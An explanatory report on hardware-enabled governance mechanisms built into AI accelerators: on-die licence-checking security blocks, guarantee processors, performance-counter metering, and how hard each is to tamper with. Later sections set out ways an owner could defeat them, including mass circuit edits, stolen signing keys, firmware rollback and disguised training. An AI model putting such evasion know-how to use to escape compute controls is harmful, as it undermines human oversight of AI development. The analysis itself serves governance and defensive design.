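# Building governance features into the AI chip die: tamper resistance and limits of coverage

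## How is an AI chip made, and where can a governance feature be added?

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU from Nvidia or a TPU from Google, that runs the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Companies that train advanced models use thousands of them. Researchers and think tanks have proposed governing AI partly through these chips, by adding circuits or firmware (the low-level code that runs on a device) that can report, prove, meter or restrict what the owner does with them. Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives three examples: a location check based on how fast the chip responds to a server, a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, and a licence that the chip uses up as it works. Similar mechanisms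 are already common in other devices, such as the one Apple uses to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones.

The most demanding proposals put the feature into the logic die, the piece of silicon in the accelerator that does the computing (the memory sits on separate chips beside it). The difficulty depends a good deal on who makes each part, and the company whose name is on an accelerator usually doesn't manufacture it. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays other firms to make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished products.

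A fab is a plant that makes chips, and a foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips other firms have designed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that started the foundry business in 1987, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

### Design and layout

Engineers first choose a new accelerator's architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units it has, how much memory sits on the die and how data moves around the chip. They then describe the circuits in a specialised programming language. Software translates this description into logic gates, places the gates and draws the wires between them. The result is a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the die.

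Chip designers buy some of their circuitry as finished blocks, called IP blocks (for "intellectual property"), and fit them into their own designs. The catalogue from TSMC and its partners had around 93,000 titles in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report for that year.

A governance circuit would be added to the die at this step, probably in the same way. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator. Each block checks for a valid usage licence, which is a signed digital message that lets the chip run for a limited time or amount of work. Without one, the block stops some necessary part of the chip. Petrie considers adding these blocks standard procedure because modern chips already contain many third-party blocks.

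The blocks seem to need little space. One block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Placing them is harder. They only work on paths that the data has to take, and every signal on a chip must arrive within its clock cycle, so adding gates to a path with little time to spare can break the design. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where the timing has some slack, but concedes that thousands of them could complicate the physical design and that the approach needs substantial work from the leading accelerator designers.

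The other main candidate for the die is larger and less developed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "guarantee processor", a dedicated processor that observes the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. It could go on the main die or elsewhere, and the chip's designer has to make that choice early. For the on-die version, they suggest giving the processor a clearly separate area, so that the designer can publish that part for outsiders to audit and keep the rest secret.

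### Tape-out, masks and wafers

Tape-out is when the designer hands the finished layout to the foundry. Before that, the layout has to pass automatic checks, for which TSMC supplies the files. A design-rule check tests whether the fab can print the layout's shapes and spacings. A layout-versus-schematic check tests whether the layout matches the circuit the engineers meant to build. Neither check covers what the circuit is for.

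The foundry then turns the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates it uses to print every copy of the die, with roughly one plate for each layer that needs a pattern. Wafer processing takes months, as the foundry deposits material, prints a pattern on it, etches it, and repeats these steps for the next layer. As an example of the overall pace, TSMC received a customer tape-out for one variant of its 3-nanometre process in 2025 and expected volume production in 2026.

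After tape-out, any change to the circuit needs new masks. When it reported results for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) described its newest accelerator platform, Vera Rubin, as in full production. The masks for those chips already exist, so a new governance circuit would have to wait for a revised or later design.

Every die printed from a given set of masks has the same circuits, so if the layout includes the governance feature, every copy has it. Petrie and Aarne note that this makes it harder to cheat by diverting some of the output before the feature is added. If the feature is a separate part added later, the chip always exists without it at some stage.

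### Test, and the writing of keys

The dies are all identical, which is less convenient for cryptographic keys. Most of the licensing designs use public-key cryptography. The authority that issues licences keeps a private key and signs them with it, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key, though, isn't secret and can be the same on every chip, so the designer can draw it into the layout as fixed wiring. Petrie prefers this for the main version of the security block, because nobody can then load the wrong key later, by accident or on purpose.

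Petrie also recommends different signing keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. A drawback of hardwiring keys is that every new key means changing at least one mask.

Anything that has to differ from chip to chip, such as a serial number or a secret key, can't come from the masks. Testing is the natural time to add it. Machines touch fine probes to each die on the wafer to find the ones that don't work, then test the working ones again after packaging. Since the test equipment is electrically connected to each chip, it can write data as well as read it. The data usually goes into a bank of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage makes permanently conductive.

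Some of the backup designs in Petrie's paper depend on this step. In one, each block shares a secret 256-bit key with the licence issuer. Another uses no cryptography and instead stores about 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain the right selection of them. Petrie says to load these bits while the chip is "still in a trusted facility". The people who run the test floor therefore handle the secrets for these designs, and they may work for the foundry or for a contractor.

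### Packaging

After wafer processing, the good dies go into packages, which join each logic die to its memory and outside connections in one unit. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thin chips next to the logic die. Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging service, so the foundry and the packager can be the same company.

These packages already hold several pieces of silicon, and they are getting larger. TSMC has been producing one version at 3.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, expected to qualify a 5.5-times version in 2026, and has a 9.5-times version in development. There is therefore room for one more small chip. Petrie and Aarne list a standalone chiplet (a small die that shares a package with others) as one possible location for the guarantee processor. The chiplet would still depend on the logic die's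 designer, who must include connections for it in the layout before tape-out.

A governance feature could also be added to the memory. HBM currently has little or no programmable computing ability, but Petrie and Aarne report that major memory makers are trying to add some. A processor inside the memory stack could access the data that the accelerator is working on, and because all leading accelerators use HBM, the same design might work across brands. The memory makers would then have to add the feature, and Nvidia names only three of them as suppliers.

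### Boards, servers and enclosures

Contract manufacturers mount the packaged accelerators on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia's NVL72 system is a rack with 72 Blackwell accelerators. Each tray has two boards, and each board has two accelerators, a CPU and two network cards. Several of the parts other than the accelerator could hold a governance feature.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred place for a governance feature is the network card. Traffic between accelerators in different servers has to pass through it, it can read the accelerator's memory directly, and data-centre owners can swap it for another make, as Amazon does in its own NVL72 systems. Petrie and Aarne also consider the server-management module, which is easy to plug in and remove, and a card in a spare expansion slot. All three options appeal because a third party might be able to add the feature without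 waiting for Nvidia to redesign a die.

An enclosure is a physical shell around a chip, board, tray or whole rack that either shows signs of tampering or disables the hardware when someone tampers with it. It protects the mechanism that checks what the accelerator is doing, but does no checking itself. It also has to let out a great deal of heat. Server assemblers are the obvious choice to fit one, although Petrie and Aarne also discuss enclosures that someone else adds to finished machines.

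### Firmware

Firmware goes on last and is the only option that needs no new hardware. Accelerators already contain small general-purpose processors for routine management and security. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 of them on each GPU. New firmware could let some of them run governance features.

Secure Boot makes a device run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so whoever holds the signing key must agree to any governance feature added in firmware. For the accelerator itself, the key holder is the designer. Network cards and management modules have their own firmware, often from other companies, so a firmware feature need not always involve the accelerator's designer, as Petrie and Aarne point out.

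### What "at the foundry" means

Even careful authors sometimes speak loosely of adding governance features "at the foundry" or of having "the manufacturer" add them. For example, Petrie and Aarne write that features in the die need significant help from the "accelerator manufacturer", by which they mean a firm like Nvidia, which has other companies fabricate its chips.

The foundry receives a finished drawing and prints it. To insert security blocks itself, it would have to work out which data paths matter, rearrange the layout around the new blocks and redo the timing, all on a design whose details the customer guards as trade secrets. It would be doing the designer's job with less information. (A foundry could slip in a small malicious alteration, and Petrie lists sabotage during manufacturing among the threats. Weaving thousands of working blocks into someone else's chip is a much bigger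 task.)

A foundry can refuse to make a chip whose layout lacks the governance feature, and a law or international agreement could oblige fabs to do so for accelerators. A fab under such an obligation is a participating fab. The designer would still do the engineering, but would have nowhere to get the chip made without the feature. The foundry would need to recognise the feature in a layout, which the usual checks don't do, and to know whose chip it is making. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

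Foundries are a useful place to regulate because there are so few of them. TSMC alone made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. There are more chip designers. Nvidia counts AMD, Intel and Huawei among its competitors, along with cloud companies that design chips for their own use, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu. A regulator could place obligations on each designer, including new start-ups, or on the handful of companies able to manufacture leading-edge logic dies.

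CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) makes the same argument about countries, saying that only a few governments would need to coordinate because a small number of allies, notably Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, hold the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period of concentrated manufacturing is coming to an end, and that developing and deploying the necessary hardware could take about as much time as remains.

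### Where the proposals came from

The idea took its current form in the debate over US export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls for the US Commerce Department, tightened its limits on AI chip sales and asked for ideas about hardware that could restrict the training of worrying models. Chips with such hardware might be exempt from the controls.

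The think tanks CNAS and RAND each published a report in January 2024. CNAS outlined a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or, where required, its operating licence was out of date. It estimated that leading firms could build this with 18 months to four years of work, partly because chips on sale already had many of the necessary features. At RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked at hardware that might justify exemptions from the export rules. As Ansari recounts, they noted that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that some added logic could tie them to limits in a licence.

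The engineering proposals then went in two directions, one of which was the off-switch. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a firmware licensing scheme in which the chip counts clock cycles and needs a new licence when its allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme that can also slow the chip down instead of stopping it. By September 2025 Petrie had moved the licence check into the die, arguing that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat firmware at a single weak point.

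The other approach is the guarantee processor, which *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) introduced as part of a system called flexHEG. A 2025 report by Petrie and Aarne describes the options in more detail and leaves open whether to put the processor on the die. They wanted something ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 and thought the network card was a promising way to get there. Their existing prototype measures an accelerator's power use from outside.

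Ansari's April 2026 review of the field sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. It places on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. So the routes into the hardware described below are well documented, but the one through the logic die is still mostly theoretical.

| Where the feature goes | Production step | Who acts |
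|---|---|---|
| Circuit in the logic die | Design and layout, before tape-out | Accelerator designer; the foundry prints it or refuses |
| Hardwired public key | Design and layout, before tape-out | Accelerator designer |
| Serial numbers and secret keys | Test | Foundry or test contractor |
| Separate chiplet | Design, then packaging | Accelerator designer and packager |
| Processor in the memory stack | Memory manufacture | Memory maker |
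| Network card, management module or plug-in card | Board and server assembly, or later | Maker of the part; server assembler or data-centre owner |
| Enclosure | Packaging, server assembly or later | Packager, server assembler or a third party |
| Firmware | Before shipping, or as an update | Holder of the signing key |

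## What would the circuitry in the die do?

There are three main designs for governance circuitry in the logic die. The first is Petrie's off-switch, which is made up of thousands of security blocks, and the second is Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor. The third, and cheapest, adds a limit to the performance counters that accelerators already have.

### The embedded off-switch

The off-switch is a "deadman's switch", meaning that the chip stops by default and runs only while approvals keep arriving. Petrie chose this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each block goes through the same steps:

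1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce, which is meant for one use only.
2. Other logic on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The result is a licence that works only for that nonce.
4. The chip returns each licence to the right block, which checks the signature against the public key wired into its circuit.
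5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs, and stops working at zero.

The allowance also starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so a stolen accelerator that has been unplugged won't run without new licences. An honest owner also needs new licences after a power cut.

Each block performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as doing some of the addition or directing data around the chip. In the smallest example, the block reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. Without an allowance, the block stops doing this and the whole computation goes wrong. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits inside them.

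The logic that carries nonces and licences needs much less protection, because a forged licence fails the check inside the block. Petrie suggests that one of the small management processors already on Nvidia's chips could do this job.

Petrie estimates that about 10 kB of data would have to leave the chip, and notes that this may worry operators who keep their data centres offline to prevent leaks. The estimate fits a chip with around 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces alone come to 160 kB (16 bytes each). For a million chips of this size, at two licences per block per day, the issuer would need to produce about 230,000 signatures a second, so many secure machines would probably have to hold copies of the signing key.

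### How much of the chip would it take up?

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block. Petrie assumes a compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, with about 9,000 gates. At the usual four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator adds little, since one published design needs only 70 transistors.

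Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

This estimate is a share of the transistors, but Petrie treats it as a share of the area. The two can differ because memory cells pack more tightly than logic. The estimate also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. But even if the true area were three times as large, it would be 1.5 percent of the die, so lack of space is unlikely to stop this design. Placing the blocks without disrupting the chip's timing looks like a much bigger problem.

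A signature circuit this small is probably slow. That hardly matters for a block that checks a couple of licences a day.

### Could an old licence work again?

An owner might save old licences and try to reuse them. This would work only if a block generated a nonce that already had a licence. Petrie estimates the chance of this by dividing the number of past licences by the number of possible nonces.

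The total in the paper's footnote is about ten times too high. The footnote multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences per block per day, and five years of 365 days. This comes to 3.65 × 10¹², but the printed total is 36 × 10¹². The intended figure may have been 10,000 blocks per chip, which the paper uses for its area estimate and which would make the printed total right.

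Correcting the printed total does not change the conclusion. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁵ with the printed total and 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected one. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block tried a new nonce each second for five years, the chance of any match would be below one in a million. A match would renew only one block, once.

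All of this assumes that the nonces are random. They come from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose exact timing varies unpredictably. An attacker who could push the circuit towards certain values would face far fewer possibilities than 2¹²⁸. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, so that the attacker would have to bias all of them.

### Blocks that make different assumptions

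A weakness in the random number generator or in ECDSA would affect every block of the main design, so Petrie sketches three other kinds of block that could sit on the same chip.

One version makes its nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licences it has used, instead of a random number. It stores the count in antifuses, the one-way electrical links described earlier. Each licence uses up one antifuse, so daily licences for five years need 1,825, or about 2,000 with a margin. Writing to antifuses takes a high voltage, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable the voltage source. The count could then stop advancing, and an old licence might work again.

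Another version avoids public-key cryptography, because quantum computers may eventually break its common algorithms. The block and the issuer share a secret 256-bit key, and the issuer uses it with AES-256, a standard cipher, to produce a licence that nobody without the key could make. The chip then contains a secret that someone could extract, so every block should have a different key to prevent one extracted key from unlocking the other blocks.

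The paper's size estimate for this version can't be right. It gives the area of an AES circuit as 20 square micrometres in a 40-nanometre process, but a single logic gate in that process takes up about one square micrometre, and AES needs thousands of gates. A realistic AES block would probably be similar in size to the main design, which is still small.

In the version with no cryptography, the nonce selects 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. Each licence reveals some of the secret, so these blocks would use monthly licences instead of daily ones. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded all the licences would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. There are about 34 million combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take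 about a year.

The estimate of a year is rough. Random selections overlap, so 100 licences would reveal about 40 percent of the bits rather than half. But the number of unknown bits varies between nonces, so an attacker who can keep requesting new nonces can wait for one with few unknown bits.

| Type of block | What it stores | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Hardwired public key | Good random numbers; secure signatures |
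| No random numbers | Hardwired public key; ID and licence count | Secure signatures; antifuses that the block can always write to |
| No public-key cryptography | Secret 256-bit key | Good random numbers; AES; secrecy of the key |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits | Good random numbers; secrecy of the bits |

Mixing them helps because they don't all fail together. Someone who found a way to forge ECDSA signatures could make licences for the main blocks, but the blocks with shared secrets would still stop, and the chip would be useless if there were enough of those in the right places. A thief who stole the issuer's list of shared secrets still couldn't unlock the public-key blocks. Petrie also suggests using several public-key algorithms, including some resistant to quantum computers, and laying out the same circuit in several different ways.

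The price of the mixture is that the chip then carries secrets, which the main design avoids.

### A guarantee processor on the die

A security block stops the chip when its allowance runs out, whatever the chip is working on. A guarantee processor runs software, so it can apply more complicated rules, including rules agreed on after the chip is made. Petrie and Aarne want this processor to accept a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it.

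The processor could draw on several kinds of data:

- the contents of the accelerator's memory
- the instructions that software sends to the accelerator
- traffic to and from other accelerators
- performance counters
- power use

It would also need a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and some cryptographic hardware. Designers could start from open-source security processors, and Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra as candidates.

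Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 percent of the accelerator's computing power. Developers would declare which calculations they were running. The guarantee processor would repeat randomly chosen parts and compare the results, so the check wouldn't depend on the rest of the chip being trustworthy.

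Their stronger version is the "interlock", in which all data and instructions have to pass a point that the guarantee processor controls, so the processor can stop the work as well as observe it. The interlock would have to keep up with very fast data flows. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the route to the wider network. By Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate, encrypting these flows would take the equivalent of 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, respectively. An interlock deep inside the die would have access to the most data but would also have to be the fastest. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out how much performance would be lost by putting a guarantee processor in the path of everything that enters and leaves the chip.

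#### Counting operations across many chips

The most detailed example in Petrie and Aarne's report is a way to count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators use this number as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Counting is easy on one chip, but training uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Each accelerator first restarts to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new count at zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate count for each accelerator whose work could have influenced that data. The receiving processor merges this log into its own. If both logs have a count for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher one.

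Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, the total is 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 MB.

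A developer could still cheat by partly training a model, saving it, and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of any large amount of outside data. The developer could use the data only after an auditor vouched for it or a waiting period passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need around 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting.

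This scheme is clever, but it places a heavy burden on honest developers, who also want to load large amounts of new data without waiting for an auditor.

### Performance counters and offline licensing

Engineers use performance counters to find out why a program runs slowly. The H100 has counters for instructions and power use, as well as for the arithmetic, memory accesses and traffic mentioned earlier.

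RAND's proposal for tying such counters to a licence is called offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without contacting a server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes its three parts: a licence for a certain amount of work, a meter that measures the work, and a "throttling action" for when the licence runs out. The licence can include the ID of one chip, so that it won't work on others, and a number that goes up with each new licence, so that the chip can reject old ones.

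The choice of meter affects what the licence limits. Memory transfers reflect the movement of model weights and training data, while traffic between accelerators indicates work spread over many chips. Clock cycles show only how long the chip has been running, but Petrie's firmware proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, uses them because they are easy to count, relatively hard to tamper with and a decent proxy for the number of operations.

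In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor they own. Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would leave an owner with a lapsed licence some ability to fix the problem. It would also leave unauthorised users a little computing power, since a hundred thousand throttled accelerators add up to a thousand at full speed.

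Ansari considers the counters the cheapest of the three designs and the weakest against a determined opponent, since they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. They also conflict with the confidential mode on Nvidia's chips, which protects a customer's data from other people with access to the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this mode disables the performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A regulator would want them on. Nvidia could perhaps give access only to a protected circuit inside the die, but the design would then need new hardware and cost more.

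Another approach avoids relying on the chip's own counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses timing and memory measurements that change when a GPU is working and remain available even if the firmware is untrustworthy. Because these measurements are statistical signs of activity, they would be a weak basis for an exact limit.

### What do the newest accelerators already contain?

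Much of the necessary security hardware is already on sale. Nvidia builds it for confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on someone else's machine without its owner being able to read the data.

According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into the silicon during manufacturing and never exposes to software or firmware. Once Secure Boot has checked the firmware, the GPU can prove its identity and condition through remote attestation. It signs a report on its hardware and firmware, and Nvidia's attestation service compares the report with the expected values. The customer sends secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after this check.

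These features have improved quickly. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur had described a confidential computing mode for Blackwell that joins up to eight GPUs and encrypts the links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises confidential computing for a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Ansari wrote in an April 2026 review that confidential computing doesn't yet support work across several GPUs, but that claim comes from a 2024 source and is out of date. In NVIDIA's tests of a large language model on B300 chips, confidential computing reduced output modestly, by 1 to 7.5 percent.

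A designer who wanted to add a governance feature could reuse each chip's unique identity, its ability to check signatures, and the encryption on its links. The chips don't have a licence check that the owner can't avoid. Confidential mode is optional, and attestation happens when the work starts. Attestation shows which firmware the chip is running, but doesn't record what the chip computes afterwards or how much.

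The hardware was also designed to resist a different kind of attacker. Nvidia's threat model covers software attacks and basic physical ones, such as reading the signals on a connector. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, but an off-switch would have to withstand an owner with a laboratory.

### What can a die measure?

A die can measure how much work it does by counting operations and clock cycles and recording how much data goes to memory or to other chips. These measurements don't show what the work is for. Petrie and Aarne observe that a single accelerator may just appear to be multiplying matrices, which it does for almost any AI task. Training a model to design medicines and training one to design toxins could produce identical counts.

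*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes between counting computation, classifying workloads and verifying their details. The die is best at counting, but its security blocks measure very little even of that, because each one counts only its own operations. The issuer learns only how many licences a chip's owner requests, and that number gives a rough upper limit on the work the chip has done.

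Classification means distinguishing AI training from other work, for example. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their training.

Kimpson (2026) has since tried something close to this with a sensor outside the chip, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current a GPU drew while it was idle, training models or running finished ones. A monitoring program learned what the current looked like during permitted work, which was everything except training. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

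This is an impressive result, and a power sensor inside the package or die might be able to do the same. But the method depends on a sample that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the sample is being recorded, the monitor can miss later training. The method also only detects training and doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do.

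The guarantee processor has the best chance of verifying details because it can read memory. It could confirm that the training data matches a dataset an auditor has approved, but the auditor would still have to read the data and decide whether it was acceptable. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with hardware enforcing a signed budget and an expiry date while any judgement about meaning or harm happens off the device. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular models or approved workloads, but someone outside the chip would have to do the approving.

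### How close are these designs to working?

Ansari rates off-switches, guarantee processors and on-chip metering as "requires R&D". This corresponds to levels 2 and 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 1 is a bare concept and the top levels are for working systems. Ansari gives a better rating, "near-term", to building on the attestation features that Nvidia already sells, but this rating does not apply to security against a government with physical access to the chips.

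As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a prototype or silicon test of Petrie's security blocks. Work on similar circuits for other purposes is also at an early stage. *BARE-AI* (2026) adds built-in performance monitors to an AI accelerator to detect attacks that flip bits in a model. The project got as far as synthesis, using software to turn the design into gates for an older 28-nanometre process and estimate their size. Its figures for the rest of the accelerator are scaled estimates.

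For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where data-centre operators are likely to cooperate, and developing guarantee processors in protective enclosures for international agreements. This seems sensible, although it leaves out the off-switch, which is the simplest of the new circuits and perhaps the easiest to test. Signature checkers, random number generators and antifuses are all familiar parts, but nobody has shown that thousands of them can sit in the data paths of a leading accelerator without slowing it down or stopping it by mistake.

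## How much harder is the die to tamper with than the package, board or firmware?

Security is the main reason to wait for a circuit in the logic die. A plug-in card would be much quicker to deploy, but its owner could pull it out. Petrie and Aarne expect hardware that the designer builds into the accelerator to offer the best security and access to data. Some of their reasons apply only to the die.

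### How the locations compare

An owner who wants to get around a governance feature could feed it false information, disconnect it, or obtain chips that never had it.

On a circuit board, signals travel between parts over connections that people can reach. For instance, a card in a spare expansion slot would receive the accelerator's data through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake that data. The server-management module has a similar weakness because it isn't on the main data path. Signals that stay inside the die are much harder to alter because reaching them requires specialised laboratory equipment.

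The network card is a better place for governance features than the other parts on the board, because traffic between servers has to pass through it. But the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchange data with each other over NVLink, which bypasses the card. An owner who removed the cards would lose the fast connection to other racks but still have a working 72-chip machine.

A feature is easiest to disconnect when it only observes. An accelerator can multiply matrices without a monitoring card, so removing the card doesn't stop it unless something in the accelerator checks for the card. The off-switch avoids this problem because each security block does part of the chip's normal work. How hard it is to disable a guarantee processor on the die depends on the layout. Petrie and Aarne think that spreading it through the accelerator would make it harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders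 to audit and to adapt to other chips. As a compromise, they suggest putting it in a clearly separate area, though this presumably also makes it easier for an attacker to find.

If the feature is on the die, stolen chips have it too, because the masks put the circuit in every copy. A thief who wanted a die without it would need a different layout, a new mask set and a fab willing to use them. If the feature is a separate part fitted later, chips stolen before then have no restrictions. A 2 percent loss from a run of a million accelerators would be 20,000 such chips, enough for a large training cluster. Petrie and Aarne say that retrofitted parts would therefore need extra supply-chain security.

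The same-mask argument covers only what the masks contain. If a chip were stolen before the secret bits for its backup security blocks were written during testing, the memory for those bits would be blank. The design would have to treat blank memory as locked, because otherwise the thief would already know the secrets.

Firmware runs on the die, so its signals are as hard to reach as those of a dedicated circuit, which Petrie and Aarne consider an advantage. But firmware is loaded after the chip is made, and older versions without the governance feature may still have valid signatures. Some devices have Rollback Protection, which rejects any version with a lower number than the one stored in secure memory. This protection still depends on the signature check at start-up, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a physical attack can sometimes defeat that check.

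| Where the feature goes | Can the owner reach its signals? | Does the chip work without it? | Can chips go missing before it is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks in the logic die | Only with laboratory equipment | No | No |
| Guarantee processor in the logic die | Only with laboratory equipment | Depends on the design | No |
| Separate chiplet | With difficulty, inside the package | Depends on the design | Yes, before packaging |
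| Network card, management module or plug-in card | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Firmware on the accelerator | Only with laboratory equipment | Yes, if the owner can replace it | Yes, and old versions may still run |

### The cost of defeating many chips

A determined owner with enough time can probably defeat any single chip. Petrie and Aarne don't aim for perfect security. They want getting around the feature to cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. (They offer the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for this kind of deterrence, which is a strange choice, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.)

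A simple formula separates the two kinds of cost:

*cost of defeat = one-time cost + (number of chips × cost per chip)*

The one-time cost covers finding a method that works, which might take a laboratory, a team of specialists and many ruined chips. The cost per chip covers repeating the method. It hardly matters to an attacker who wants to steal a model's weights, who may need to defeat only one device, but training a large model without licences requires thousands of chips. Petrie designed the off-switch to prevent this unlicensed training, and aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

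With the off-switch, an attacker has to succeed thousands of times on each chip. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual rule of computer security, that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker must disable 5,000 of them. Tampering with 10,000 chips would then take 50 million edits. If a machine could make one edit a minute, day and night, the job would take about 95 machine-years. A feature that relied on a single circuit might need only one edit per chip, and the same machine would finish all 10,000 chips in a week.

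That is a very large difference, but Petrie's main adversary, a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion, could perhaps afford a hundred machines and finish 95 machine-years of work within a year. At one minute per edit, each chip would need 83 hours of machine time, which would cost about $17,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the blocks might not even make stolen chips unprofitable. At one hour per edit, the total would be about 5,700 machine-years, and each chip would cost $1 million to edit.

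The success rate may matter even more than the speed. If each edit has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the useful circuits intact, and one mistake ruins the chip, then only 0.7 percent of chips survive 5,000 edits. The attacker would need about 1.5 million chips to end up with 10,000 working ones. If the success rate per edit is 99.99 percent, about 61 percent of chips survive and the attack looks practical again.

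Several of Petrie's proposals are meant to make edits slower and riskier. The designer could put the security transistors beside the useful ones, so that a small editing error damages the chip. Each block could have several copies of its usage counter, so that disabling the block takes more than one edit. Some blocks could go in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layers of the memory stack. Leading-edge chips also have features too small for the most common editing tools to resolve. The case for the off-switch depends at least as much on these details as on the number of blocks.

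### Flaws that unlock every chip

These calculations assume that the attacker has to repeat the work on each chip, which isn't always true. Someone who steals the private key that signs usage licences can issue valid licences for every chip with the matching public key. The cost per chip then falls to almost nothing, whether each chip has one security block or ten thousand. Putting the feature on the die doesn't help either, because the stolen key would work just as well if the feature were on a card on the board.

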